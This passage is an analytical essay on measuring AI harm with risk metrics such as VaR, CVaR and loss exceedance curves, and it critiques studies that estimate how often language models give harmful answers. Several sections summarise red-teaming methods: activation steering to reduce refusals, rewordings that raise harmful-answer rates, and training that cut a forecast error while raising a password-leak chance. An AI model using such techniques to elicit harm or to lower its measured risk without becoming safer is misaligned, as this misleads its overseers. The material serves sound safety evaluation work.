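Bank regulators used to set capital for trading losses from VaR at 99%. The Basel Committee's *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2013) set out the decision to replace VaR with expected shortfall at 97.5%. The committee, which coordinates bank regulation internationally, objected that VaR misses tail risk and that the old rule had given banks an incentive to take more of it. For example, a bank that insures others against an event with a 0.5% chance collects the premiums, while the payout lies beyond its 99% VaR.

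The committee chose a 97.5% level for expected shortfall because it captures a broadly similar level of risk to the old 99% VaR. For a normal distribution with mean zero, the two measures are nearly equal, with expected shortfall at 2.34 standard deviations and VaR at 2.33. For a power law, expected shortfall is higher than VaR by about 10% when the tail index is 3 and by about 63% when it is 1.5.

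The committee also thought expected shortfall would give more stable results and often be less sensitive to extreme observations. The second claim is doubtful when losses have heavy tails, because one enormous loss can dominate an average of the worst outcomes while barely changing a percentile.

As well as changing the measure, the committee proposed calibrating expected shortfall to the most severe 12 months in a record going back at least to 2005. It did so because banks had fitted their models to current market conditions before the financial crisis, and so held too little capital when the crisis came.

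Under the current rule (Bank for International Settlements, 2026), banks that use their own models must compute expected shortfall at 97.5% every day. Banks have so far been slow to adopt internal models. UBS and Bank of Montreal, which are already under the new rules, chose the regulators' standardised approach instead (Wood, 2026, *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve*). Temporary relief granted in June has done little to encourage internal models in Europe (Bautzer, 2026, *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption*). In the United States, the proposal for the wider package of bank rules had no deadline when Bautzer and Wilkes (2026) wrote *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*. The Basel Committee also used expected shortfall to calibrate capital requirements under the standardised approach.

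Banks' use of the 97.5% level is not in itself a reason to use it for AI systems. About six of the roughly 250 trading days in a year fall in the worst 2.5%, so a bank soon has data on days that bad. An assessor who measures an AI system's loss by the year would wait 40 years, on average, for one year that bad.

### Two regimes

Systems A, B and C have the same expected harm, 0.1 deaths a year. Their CVaRs depend heavily on the confidence level.

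| System | Yearly accident risk | Deaths in an accident | 95% CVaR | 99.9% CVaR | 99.9999% CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2 | 100 | 100 |
| C | 1 in 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 2 | 100 | 100,000 |

At 95% and at 99.9%, CVaR cannot separate B from C, although an accident with C kills a thousand times as many people. All the entries come from one formula. If a system can cause only one size of loss, M, with probability p, then

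CVaR = M × min(1, p/(1 − α)).

Nagaraj and Lee use this formula for faults in an AI model that many agents share. *Risk-Sensitive Learning in Population Games under Extreme Events* (2026) arrives at the same formula for agents who learn how likely a rare disaster is. Once their estimate of that probability reaches 1 − α, further increases don't change their choices.

When p is below 1 − α, the worst 1 − α share of outcomes contains every accident, and the rest of it is accident-free. This holds for losses of any number of sizes. If the chance of any loss at all is below 1 − α, the losses in the worst share add up to the whole of expected harm, so

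CVaR = E[L] / (1 − α).

If each system's chance of causing any loss is no larger than the tail probability, CVaR is expected harm divided by that probability. It therefore ranks these systems in the same order as expected harm does. At 95%, this applies to B and C, which both score 0.1/0.05 = 2.

A's bad years make up 10% of all years, so half of them fall outside the worst 5%, and its score is 1 instead of 2. The 95% CVaR ranks A as safer than B and C because it leaves out half of A's deaths, not because it gives extra weight to accidents with 100 or 100,000 deaths.

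At the other extreme, the chance of the worst loss is at least 1 − α. The worst share then contains only that loss, so CVaR equals it regardless of how far its probability exceeds 1 − α. A system that killed one person every year would have a 95% CVaR of 1, the same as A, which kills one person every ten years on average.

This is a serious defect in a guide to spending. The safeguard from the first section, which halves the chance of an accident, leaves A's CVaR at 1 at all three confidence levels. By that measure it is worthless on A, although it saves as many lives there, on average, as on B or C. On B it halves the 95% and 99.9% CVaRs but does not change the 99.9999% CVaR, which would start to fall only once safeguards had made accidents more than a thousand times rarer. On C it halves CVaR at every level in the table.

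Nagaraj and Lee's tail-dominance theorem is a case of this second regime. Suppose that with probability q an attacker who wants to do as much damage as possible strikes the shared AI model and causes a loss of M. Otherwise, an attacker who wants money causes a smaller loss of at most B. The theorem states that CVaR equals M at every confidence level α of 1 − q or higher, whatever the smaller losses are. This follows directly because the worst 1 − α share of outcomes then contains only strikes on the shared model.

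They conclude that ordinary attacks, which make up most of the historical record, have no bearing on the tail. That is right only if the confidence level is at least 1 − q. Suppose the strike would cost $1 billion and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, and ordinary attacks cost at most $10 million. At 99.9%, CVaR is $1 billion. At the 97.5% level that banks use, it is between $40 million and about $50 million, and ordinary attacks can account for up to a fifth of it. Where the theorem applies, CVaR also does not depend on q. A defence that cut the chance of the strike from 10% to 5% would leave the 97.5% CVaR unchanged.

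The same limitation appears in their model of a growing fleet of AI agents. A larger fleet is a more attractive target, so attackers try harder, and the CVaR of the loss per agent rises with fleet size until it reaches a plateau. By their formula, the plateau begins once the chance of an attack reaches 1 − α, which is one in 40 when α is 97.5%, although their proof places it where an attack is certain. Beyond that point, the chance of an attack can rise much further without changing the CVaR per agent.

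The regime also depends on the unit of assessment. Suppose one use in 1,000 of an AI system causes a loss of $1 million, and failures are independent. For a single use, expected harm is $1,000 and the 95% CVaR is $20,000, or 20 times the expected harm. Over a year with 10,000 uses, expected harm is $10 million and the 95% CVaR is about $17 million, or 1.7 times the expected harm. The confidence level alone is therefore a poor guide to how cautious a grade is, and the assessor also has to state the period and the number of uses.

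### CVaR under a power law

A power law has no largest loss, so neither regime applies exactly. CVaR still has a simple form. As Norton, Khokhlov and Uryasev (2018) show in *Calculating CVaR and bPOE for Common Probability Distributions*, the losses above any threshold of a Pareto distribution follow another Pareto distribution, with the same tail index and the threshold as its minimum. For a above 1, their mean is the threshold times the factor a/(a − 1) from the first section. Taking VaR as the threshold gives

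CVaR = VaR × a/(a − 1).

If the minimum loss is 1, VaR is the loss x at which 1/xᵃ = 1 − α, which gives x = (1/(1 − α))^(1/a).

| Tail index a | Mean loss | CVaR ÷ VaR | 95% VaR | 95% CVaR | 99.9% VaR | 99.9% CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 4.1 | 10 | 15 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 4.5 | 8.9 | 32 | 63 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 3 | 7.4 | 22 | 100 | 300 |
| 1.1 | 11 | 11 | 15 | 168 | 534 | about 5,900 |
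| 1 or less | Infinite | No finite value | 20 or more | Infinite | 1,000 or more | Infinite |

The ratio of CVaR to VaR here does not depend on the confidence level. With a thin tail, it would shrink toward 1 as the confidence level rises. For an exponential distribution, Norton and colleagues find that CVaR exceeds VaR by the mean at every level, so the difference becomes smaller relative to VaR as VaR grows.

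CVaR is more sensitive to the tail index, a, than expected harm is. Lowering a from 2 to 1.1 multiplies the mean by 5.5, the 99.9% VaR by 17 and the 99.9% CVaR by 93. An assessor who switches from expected harm to CVaR out of caution therefore gets a grade that depends more on the tail index, which is the number they know least about.

When the index a is 1 or less, as it may well be for cyber incidents, CVaR, like the mean, is infinite at every confidence level. VaR stays finite and can still be used to compare systems. With an index of 0.7, the 95% VaR is 72, but this doesn't measure how bad the losses beyond 72 are.

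A cap on losses makes CVaR finite, but CVaR is even more sensitive to the cap than the mean is. With a = 0.5 and losses above the cap counted as equal to it, raising the cap from 10,000 to 100 million raises the 95% CVaR 111-fold, from 3,600 to about 400,000, while the mean rises a hundredfold. The 99.9% CVaR averages the worst one in 1,000 accidents. Under the lower cap, one accident in 100 reaches 10,000, so every loss in that average is 10,000 and CVaR equals the cap the assessor chose.

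### Choosing the confidence level

No single level suits all three example systems. Telling B from C requires a level above 99.9%, where modest improvements to B no longer change its score.

An assessor can choose a loss x instead of α. Norton and colleagues describe a measure for this, the buffered probability of exceedance, which is the inverse of CVaR. It gives the fraction of outcomes, counted from the worst, whose average loss is x. For a Pareto distribution with tail exponent a, this fraction is (a/(a − 1))ᵃ times the ordinary chance of exceeding x. That multiple is 4 when a is 2 and about 14 when a is 1.1, so a heavier tail makes the test stricter even if the chance of exceeding x is the same.

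The buffered probability fixes a flaw in the first section's limit on accidents with 100 or more deaths, which B failed but C passed. For a loss of 100 deaths, it is one in 1,000 for both B and C, because the worst thousandth of C's years also averages 100 deaths. Both would fail a limit of one in 10,000, while A would pass because it never kills more than one person a year. The measure still treats B and C as equals, and it is uninformative when the mean loss is infinite, because it is then 1 for every x.

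Another option is a spectral measure, which Acerbi (2002) introduces in *Spectral measures of risk*. It averages CVaR over many confidence levels, using weights that the assessor chooses, which cannot be negative and must add up to 1. A worse outcome therefore never gets less weight than a better one of the same probability, and Acerbi shows that this property is what makes the measure coherent. He also shows how to convert an investor's risk aversion into a set of weights, and vice versa.

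For example, an assessor could average expected harm and CVaR at 95%, 99.9% and 99.9999%, giving each of the four a quarter of the weight. A then scores 0.8, B scores 51 and C scores about 25,000. This separates all three systems and restores some of the sensitivity to the chance of an accident that CVaR at a single high level lacks. Halving that chance for B lowers its score from 51 to 38, even though its CVaR at 99.9999% stays the same.

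The scores depend almost entirely on the weights, though. Nearly all of C's 25,000 comes from the 99.9999% level, which has a quarter of the weight. If the assessor moved that quarter to expected harm, B and C would tie again, at about 26. Acerbi's method can turn an attitude to risk into weights, but someone still has to decide whose attitude to use, since deaths from AI have no investor whose attitude could be used. No choice of weights makes the measure usable when the tail index is 1 or less, because every CVaR in the average is infinite.

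## Estimating the tail from tests of language models

An assessor needs a loss distribution to compute CVaR. For a new AI system, most of the evidence comes from tests, in which the assessor sends prompts to the model and scores its answers. The simplest method is to treat those scores as losses. *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) did this for eleven language models and ranked them by 95% CVaR.

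### Ranking models by the CVaR of test scores

They sent every model the same 901 prompts on socially sensitive subjects, some of them from an existing test of bias. Three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) judged each answer without information about which model had written it. The scoring has four steps:

1. Each judge rates the answer for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and factual unreliability, which gives four scores between 0 (harmless) and 1.
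2. For each of the four, a formula merges the three judges' scores into a value between their average and their maximum. For example, scores of 0, 0 and 0.9 become 0.68.
3. Each merged score h becomes −ln(1 − h), and the sum of the four results is the answer's "log-risk". A score of 0.5 contributes 0.7, a score of 0.9 contributes 2.3 and a score of 0.99 contributes 4.6.
4. The model's 95% CVaR is its average log-risk on the worst 5% of prompts, or about 45 of the 901.

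| Model | Mean log-risk | 95% CVaR | 95% interval for the CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.16 | 1.69 | 1.31 to 2.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.46 | 3.50 | 3.15 to 3.83 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.45 | 3.78 | 3.30 to 4.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.56 | 3.87 | 3.48 to 4.27 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.59 | 3.90 | 3.34 to 4.67 |
| GPT-4o | 0.75 | 4.52 | 4.07 to 4.94 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.21 | 5.29 | 4.95 to 5.61 |
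| DeepSeek Chat | 1.30 | 5.73 | 5.11 to 6.49 |
| Mistral Large | 1.32 | 5.99 | 5.28 to 6.88 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.97 | 7.93 | 6.65 to 9.33 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.15 | 8.40 | 6.89 to 10.17 |

The intervals come from a bootstrap. The researchers drew 901 prompts at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recomputed every CVaR. They did this 10,000 times. By this test, 44 of the 55 pairs of models have reliably different CVaRs.

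The results of Abhishek and colleagues barely support their conclusion that average scores hide large differences in the tail. Ordering the models by the mean instead of CVaR swaps only one pair, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose intervals overlap heavily on both measures. Lowering the confidence level from 95% to 90% also swaps one pair. The worst model scores 13.7 times as high as the best on the mean but only 5.0 times as high on CVaR, although the paper describes the models as further apart on CVaR. The paper also presents gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek Chat as an example of two models whose order depends on the measure, but they rank seventh and eighth on both.

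Even the factor of 5.0 depends on the scale. Without the logarithm in step 3, the four scores would combine into a number between 0 and 1. The worst model's CVaR would be only 1.3 times the best model's, and Qwen3 235B would rank as safer than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Abhishek and colleagues say that their scores rank answers by harmfulness and do not measure real-world harm. But CVaR is an average, so it depends on the distances between scores as well as their order.

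The choice of judges also affects the results slightly, since two of the three are among the models being tested. Leaving out either of those two changes the order of three pairs, while leaving out GPT-5.1 changes nothing. A model can also score well by refusing to answer. The worst 5% of test prompts may not resemble the worst 5% of real use, because a type of prompt that makes up a tenth of the test might appear once in a million conversations. SHARP is therefore a reasonable way to compare test scores, but its CVaR does not estimate the tail of a loss distribution.

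### What a test without failures rules out

Nine hundred prompts can reveal only fairly common failures. A larger test helps less than one might expect. If a model fails with probability p on each prompt, independently, the chance of no failures in n prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n when n is large.

The 2,995 clean trials in the first section come from this formula. A million prompts without a failure give an upper bound of about 3 failures in a million. Popular language models answer billions of prompts a day, and a failure rate at that bound would produce about 30,000 failures in ten billion prompts. The assessor would need 30 billion clean tests to lower the bound to one expected failure in ten billion prompts.

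The bound also assumes that the test prompts come from the same distribution as real ones and that the judge catches every failure. It doesn't limit the damage from a failure. If one failure can cost at most $1 million, a failure rate of at most 3 in a million gives an expected loss of at most $3 per use, but without a maximum cost, the bound on the failure rate doesn't limit the expected loss.

Suppose instead that the assessor has a record of actual losses. If the variance is finite, the error of the sample mean shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so cutting the error tenfold takes 100 times as much data. If the losses follow a power law with a tail index a between 1 and 2, the variance is infinite and the error shrinks more slowly. The largest of n losses grows roughly as n^(1/a), so it alone can shift the average by about n^(1/a)/n. At a = 1.5, this shift shrinks only with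 the cube root of n, so cutting the error tenfold takes 1,000 times as much data. At a = 1.1, it takes 100 billion times as much.

CVaR needs even more data, because at the 95% level it uses only the worst twentieth of the sample. For a Pareto distribution with a = 1.5, the percentage error of CVaR at the 95% level is about 2.7 times that of the mean, and at 99.9% it is about ten times. SHARP avoids this problem because its scores have a maximum, so its bootstrap intervals are fairly trustworthy for the scores themselves. Bootstrap intervals would not be trustworthy for losses with infinite variance.

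### Extrapolating from the highest scores

Most safety tests record only whether an answer was harmful. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each prompt by measuring the probability that it produces a harmful answer. A prompt that never produces a harmful answer during the test might still have a one-in-a-million chance of doing so. In a large deployment, a million such prompts would have a 63% chance of producing at least one harmful answer.

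Their method forecasts the probability for the riskiest prompt in a deployment much larger than the test. It converts each prompt's probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. It takes the ten highest scores in the test and fits a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. Extending the line gives a forecast for rarer prompts. The method relies on extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, which shows that the tails of many distributions become approximately straight on such a plot.

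For example, suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has a 10⁻⁶ chance of a harmful answer and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 10⁻⁴ chance. If the line is straight, every tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the exponent by the same factor, here two-thirds. The exponent is then about −2.67 for the riskiest prompt in 10,000 and −1.78 for the riskiest in 100,000, which is a chance of about one in 60.

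Jones and colleagues tested this on two Claude models, before and after safety training, using requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had 100,000 machine-written prompts for each substance. From tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the probability that the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts would elicit the instructions. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler forecast that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time.

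The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Since 72% of forecasts missed by less than one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. To save compute, most of the experiments also measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, or of a key word in it, instead of the probability of any harmful answer.

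Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. They measured the probability that a model's reply begins with an offensive word. They tested eleven open models, six from the Qwen3 family and five from Gemma 3, with between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. For every model, the typical forecast from 44 test prompts was too low for at least some deployment sizes. At each model's worst deployment size, the true probability was between 5 and 246 times the forecast, and larger models were not consistently better or worse.

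A test of 44 prompts is much smaller than those Jones and colleagues used, so these factors probably overstate the error in a serious evaluation. But forecasts from larger tests can also be wrong, in either direction. Schwarzer and Niekum examined nearly the same score on the smallest Qwen3 model, with deployments ten times the size of the test. The average forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts but too high with 5,000 and 25,000. An assessor therefore cannot correct the forecast by adding a fixed safety margin.

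They trace the errors to two assumptions. The first is that the line stays straight all the way to the riskiest prompt in deployment, but it bends if the tail of the scores is heavier or lighter than exponential. The second is that the test contains every kind of prompt that produces the highest scores in deployment. If a new style of attack makes up one prompt in 1,000, a test of 44 prompts has a 4% chance of including it, while a deployment of 10,000 prompts would include about ten examples. No forecasting method can detect a kind of prompt missing from its data if the model's behaviour on other prompts gives no clue to it.

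### Training models to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum change the model to make the forecast more accurate. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts at random into a small test and a large simulated deployment. They forecast the deployment's highest scores from the test and adjust the model to reduce the squared error of the forecast.

But a model can become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In one experiment with a model instructed never to reveal a password, training on forecast error alone cut the squared error from 2.9 to 0.33 but raised the highest chance of a leak from about 11% to more than 50%. The main method therefore blocks any adjustment that would raise a prompt's risk score. With this safeguard, the squared error fell by a factor of about 60 and the highest chance of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude. Training directly against leaks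 lowered the risk about as much, but reduced the squared error by a factor of less than six.

The main method failed on the WildChat prompts. The models stopped giving usable replies and wrote mostly asterisks. A gentler version, which keeps each prompt's risk closer to its original value, left the models able to answer ordinary questions. It cut the squared error 3.2-fold, which reduces the typical error by only about 44%. The forecast improved for 33 of 40 sets of prompts kept out of training.

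The approach looks more useful to developers than to outside assessors. It requires a deployment-sized set of prompts for training, and it could lower a model's risk score without making the model safer. Schwarzer and Niekum recommend checking for this with measurements not used in training. In one such check, they read complete replies as well as first words and found no leaks in 8,064 replies from each trained model, compared with 388 leaks from the original model.

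### Sampling from a less safe version of the model

Importance sampling, a standard technique for estimating the probability of rare events, is an alternative to extrapolation. It makes failures common enough to count, then corrects the estimate for that change. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, apply it by altering a model's internal activity so that the model refuses less often. They sample answers from the altered model and weight each harmful one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.

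For example, suppose half of the altered model's answers to a request are harmful, and the altered model is 5,000 times more likely than the original to give each of these harmful answers. Each then counts as 1/5,000, so the estimated probability of a harmful answer from the original is 0.5/5,000, or one in 10,000. An assessor who sampled the original directly would need 10,000 attempts, on average, to see one harmful answer.

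Angell and colleagues tested five open models on 313 harmful requests, without trying to get around the models' safety training. Their method matched the estimates from direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. With 500 answers, it could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. Testing a single answer per request can be misleading. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B each answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when the researchers took only the most likely reply. In the direct samples, which had 10,000 answers per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%.

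An estimate for one prompt is a poor predictor of the risk from similar prompts. When another model reworded each request in 25 ways, without trying to make a harmful answer more likely, the probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the chance that Microsoft's Phi-4 model would answer harmfully was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the most effective rewording.

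Angell and colleagues combine their estimates with extreme value theory to predict the riskiest prompt in a deployment. Their method is much like that of Jones and colleagues, but it uses the probability of any harmful answer instead of the probability of a fixed sentence. The predictions were accurate on unseen prompts, but the test was fairly easy. They split the 7,725 rewordings at random, so different wordings of the same request were on both sides of the split.

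The method requires a reliable judge of harm and access to the model's weights, which outside assessors rarely have for the leading commercial models. It also assumes that the altered model produces the same kinds of harmful answer as the original. If the original has a rare kind of failure that the altered model almost never produces, the estimate will usually be too low, and nothing in the sample will show the error. Direct sampling of 10,000 answers cannot verify estimates far below one in 10,000, and some published estimates are below one in a billion. Schwarzer and Niekum also object that deliberately causing severe failures may be dangerous even in a test. This matters more for an agent with access to real tools than for a chatbot whose answers nobody acts on.

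### Provable bounds

Every method so far gives an estimate or a statistical bound, and either can be wrong by bad luck. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, July 2026) bounds the probability of a harmful answer without that risk.

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. All possible answers to a prompt therefore form a tree, and the probability of any branch is the product of the probabilities along it. Nazeri and colleagues search the tree for harmful branches and add up their probabilities. If the beginning of an answer is harmful, they count every continuation as harmful, so they don't need to search that branch further. The true probability of harm is at least this sum, however much of the tree the search has missed.

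To find harmful branches quickly, they steer the search by changing the model's internal activity, much as Angell and colleagues do. If the steering works badly, the search finds fewer harmful branches and the bound is weaker but still valid. This is an advantage over importance sampling, where a badly chosen altered model can give a misleading estimate.

The bound is only a lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer to one prompt. If a regulator allowed a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer and the search found harmful branches with a total probability of three in a million, the model would certainly exceed the limit, given the judge's definition of harm. If the search found none, the bound would be zero, but the model might still be unsafe. An equally certain upper bound would require showing that almost all the probability lies on harmless branches, and there are far too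 many of those to check.

Nazeri and colleagues fall back on sampling for an upper bound. Their version of the zero-failure formula allows for error in both directions, so at 95% confidence it gives about 3.7/n instead of 3/n. The bound holds only for one prompt and one set of sampling settings. In their example, a prompt that had produced no harmful answers produced four under a setting that makes the model's word choice more varied.

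### Checking tail forecasts against outcomes

However an assessor makes a tail forecast, someone should later compare it with the actual losses. This is straightforward for forecasts of the mean. The checker averages the squared difference between forecast and loss over many periods, and the forecast with the lowest average is the most accurate. A measure is elicitable if some scoring rule of this kind always gives its true value the best average score.

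VaR is elicitable too. For 95% VaR, the scoring rule gives a penalty of 0.95 for each dollar by which the loss exceeds the forecast and 0.05 for each dollar by which it falls short. The average penalty is lowest when the loss exceeds the forecast 5% of the time.

No such rule exists for CVaR. Take the earlier system with a 4% chance of losing 100, whose 95% CVaR is 80, and another that always loses 80. Now let a coin toss decide each period which system runs. The loss is 100 with probability 2%, 80 with probability 50% and 0 otherwise, so the worst 5% of outcomes average

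(0.02 × 100 + 0.03 × 80) / 0.05 = 88.

If a scoring rule for CVaR existed, 80 would be the best forecast for each system. The average score for the coin toss is the average of the two systems' scores, so 80 would also be the best forecast for the coin toss. But the true CVaR of the coin toss is 88, so no such rule can exist.

The problem disappears if the assessor forecasts VaR and CVaR together. Let v be the forecast of VaR, c the forecast of CVaR (a positive number) and L the loss that occurs. One suitable score, where lower is better, is

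ln c + [v + max(L − v, 0)/(1 − α)] / c.

The average of the expression in square brackets is lowest when v is the true VaR, and that lowest average is the true CVaR, by Rockafellar and Uryasev's minimisation formula. The average score is then ln c + CVaR/c, which is lowest when c is the true CVaR.

So CVaR's lack of elicitability is only a weak reason to prefer VaR. The shortage of bad outcomes is a more serious obstacle to scoring forecasts. For the system with a 4% chance of losing 100, the correct forecast is a VaR of 0 and a CVaR of 80. It has a better average score than a forecast that halves the CVaR to 40 (5.38 against 5.69, where lower is better). But in every period without a loss, the forecast of 40 scores better, 3.69 against 4.38, and the first loss takes 25 periods on average. If losses have infinite variance, the average scores also converge slowly, for the same reason that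 the sample mean does. For a system like C, which has an accident once in a million years, an assessor who understated the CVaR would almost certainly have the better record for as long as anyone scored the forecasts.

### Training that lowers CVaR

Developers can also use CVaR as a target for training. Language models often learn from a reward model, which scores answers by human preference, and ordinary training raises the average score. An earlier method, risk-averse RLHF, instead raises the average of the lowest-scoring answers, at a fixed confidence level. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a single model that takes the level as an input, so a user can ask for more caution in medical advice than in fiction without retraining. The training goal is the CVaR of the answers to each prompt, averaged over prompts. This gives extra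 weight to a prompt's worst answers but not to the worst prompts, so a one-in-a-million prompt that always produces a terrible answer counts no more than in ordinary training. Training is also unlikely to correct a harmful answer that is too rare to appear among the samples.

### When to report no tail figure

R-BED, Srivastava's November 2026 framework for deployed AI, proposes that assessors report VaR or CVaR only where a defensible loss distribution exists. Otherwise, they should report bounds and stress scenarios rather than invent a tail figure. A stress scenario describes a severe but plausible event, such as the failure of a component that many systems share, and estimates the resulting loss. The assessor lists the scenario's assumptions but does not need to give it a probability. Every system with the authority to act at scale needs at least one stress scenario, even if its expected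 loss is low.

Few tests of language models come close to meeting this condition. Srivastava splits the expected loss from a failure into three factors: the probability of the failure, the probability that it causes harm despite the safeguards, and the average severity of that harm. Extrapolation, importance sampling and provable bounds address only the first factor. They can show that a model gives dangerous instructions once in a million attempts, but not how often a filter would stop the answer, how often someone would act on it, or how many people would die.

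The tail can probably be estimated for some narrow systems. A customer-service agent that handles thousands of refunds a day, each capped at $500 by a separate server, soon builds up a record of losses. Its operator could defend a 95% CVaR for daily losses, as long as the calculation allowed for one error affecting many refunds at once. No comparable record exists for a general-purpose model that might help with a cyberattack or a pathogen.

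Under this rule, a regulator who has to compare models would still need another measure, because stress scenarios without probabilities do not rank systems and two assessors may choose scenarios of very different severity. The rule is also less strict about expected loss, for which Srivastava asks assessors to disclose heavy tails but does not ask them to withhold the figure. Yet when the tail index is close to 1, very rare accidents also account for much of the expected loss, so an assessor who cannot defend a CVaR estimate for such a system cannot defend an estimate of its expected harm either.

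## Loss exceedance curves: keeping the whole distribution

Expected harm and CVaR each reduce a loss distribution to one number, so the assessor has to decide in advance which part of the distribution matters. With a loss exceedance curve, the assessor can decide later, because the curve shows the yearly chance of exceeding each size of loss. Insurers build such curves for hurricanes and earthquakes, simulating the worst losses because their own records are too short to contain them.

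### Building a curve from scenarios

The simulation has five steps:

1. List the scenarios that could cause a loss.
2. Give each scenario a yearly frequency, which is the average number of times it happens in a year.
3. Give each scenario a severity distribution, which describes how large the loss is when it happens.
4. Simulate one year by drawing a number of events for each scenario, usually from a Poisson distribution, and then a loss for each event.
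5. Repeat this for thousands of years and count the share of years in which the loss exceeds each size.

Take an invented AI agent that pays invoices for a group of companies. It makes 1.3 serious payment errors a year on average, each costing between $1 million and $6 million, with a mean of $3 million. Criminals also hijack it about once in ten years. A hijack costs at least $10 million and follows a power law with a tail index of 1.5, so its mean cost is $30 million. Ten simulated years might look like this:

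| Year | Losses ($ million) | Largest loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 2, 2, 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 12 (a hijack) | 12 | 12 |
| 6 | 1, 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 7 | 6, 3 | 6 | 9 |
| 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 9 | 4, 4, 3 | 4 | 11 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Ten simulated years are far too few for a reliable estimate. The average total is $5 million, but the inputs imply an expected harm of 1.3 × $3 million + 0.1 × $30 million, or $6.9 million a year. The sample average is lower mainly because the only hijack cost less than the $30 million average. With these inputs, hijacks costing more than $1 billion happen on average once in 10,000 years, so even a 10,000-year simulation has a 37% chance of containing none.

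A longer simulation removes this sampling error but adds no evidence about hijacks. The far end of the curve depends on the tail index the assessor chose. With an index of 1.1 instead of 1.5, a billion-dollar hijack happens about once in 1,600 years.

### Single events and yearly totals

The ten years give two different curves, one for the largest single loss in a year and one for the year's total.

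| Size of loss | Years in which the largest loss was higher | Years in which the total was higher |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 2 in 10 | 4 in 10 |
| $10 million | 1 in 10 | 2 in 10 |

A year's total loss is never smaller than its largest single loss, so the curve for the total is never below the event curve. The two curves are the same for systems A, B and C, which have at most one accident a year. They differ most for systems that cause many moderate losses. An insurer that pays only for single losses above $10 million needs the event curve, while a company that wants to know whether it can survive a year's losses needs the curve for the total.

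The event curve also depends on what counts as one event. If a single faulty update caused all three errors in year 9, they arguably form one event costing $11 million. The event curve at $10 million then rises from 1 year in 10 to 2 in 10, but the curve for the total stays the same.

Some event curves show frequency instead of probability, as F-N curves do for deaths. The two are almost equal for rare events but not for common ones. The invoice agent causes 1.4 losses a year on average, yet the chance of at least one loss in a year is about 75%.

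A return period is 1 divided by the yearly probability of exceeding a given loss. In the ten simulated years, the return period for exceeding $10 million is ten years for a single event and five for the total, so the figure is ambiguous unless the assessor states which curve it comes from. The term is also misleading because losses don't arrive on schedule. A loss with a 100-year return period has a 1% chance of happening in any year, a 10% chance of happening at least once in a decade and a 63% chance of happening at least once in a century. The decade and century figures assume that the system never changes, but few AI systems run unchanged for two years, so a return period of 1,000 years is better expressed as a 0.1% chance in the coming year.

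### Reading other measures off the curve

Expected harm is the area under the curve for the yearly total, which is $5 million here. The area under the curve for the largest loss is only $3.5 million, because that curve leaves out the year's other losses. A frequency curve includes every event, so the area under it is also $5 million.

VaR is the loss at which the curve for the total falls to a height of 1 − α. At the 80% level, this is $9 million, since the total was higher in two of the ten years. CVaR also uses the area under the curve to the right of that point:

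CVaR = VaR + (area to the right of VaR) / (1 − α).

The curve's height is 0.2 between $9 million and $11 million, and 0.1 between $11 million and $12 million. The area is therefore $0.5 million, and CVaR is 9 + 0.5/0.2, or $11.5 million. This matches the average of the two worst years.

Readers can compute CVaR at any level from a published exceedance curve for total harm, but they can't reconstruct the curve from expected harm and a single CVaR. However, drawing the curve as a smooth line can make its right-hand end look better supported than it is.

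### Randomness in outcomes and uncertainty about the curve

Kaplan and Garrick drew their curve by sorting scenarios by damage and adding up their probabilities, starting with the worst. They also distinguished "frequency", how often an outcome would occur if the same situation repeated many times, from "probability", the assessor's degree of confidence. A single curve does not separate the two. An assessor who does not know the frequencies has a family of possible curves, each with some probability of being correct.

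The difference is easy to miss over a single year. Suppose two AI models each have a 10% chance of causing a $100 million accident next year. The first has such accidents at random, in one year out of ten on average. The second either has a hidden flaw that will cause one every year or is perfectly safe, and the assessor thinks the flaw is 10% likely. Averaged over the assessor's uncertainty, both models have the same exceedance curve for next year.

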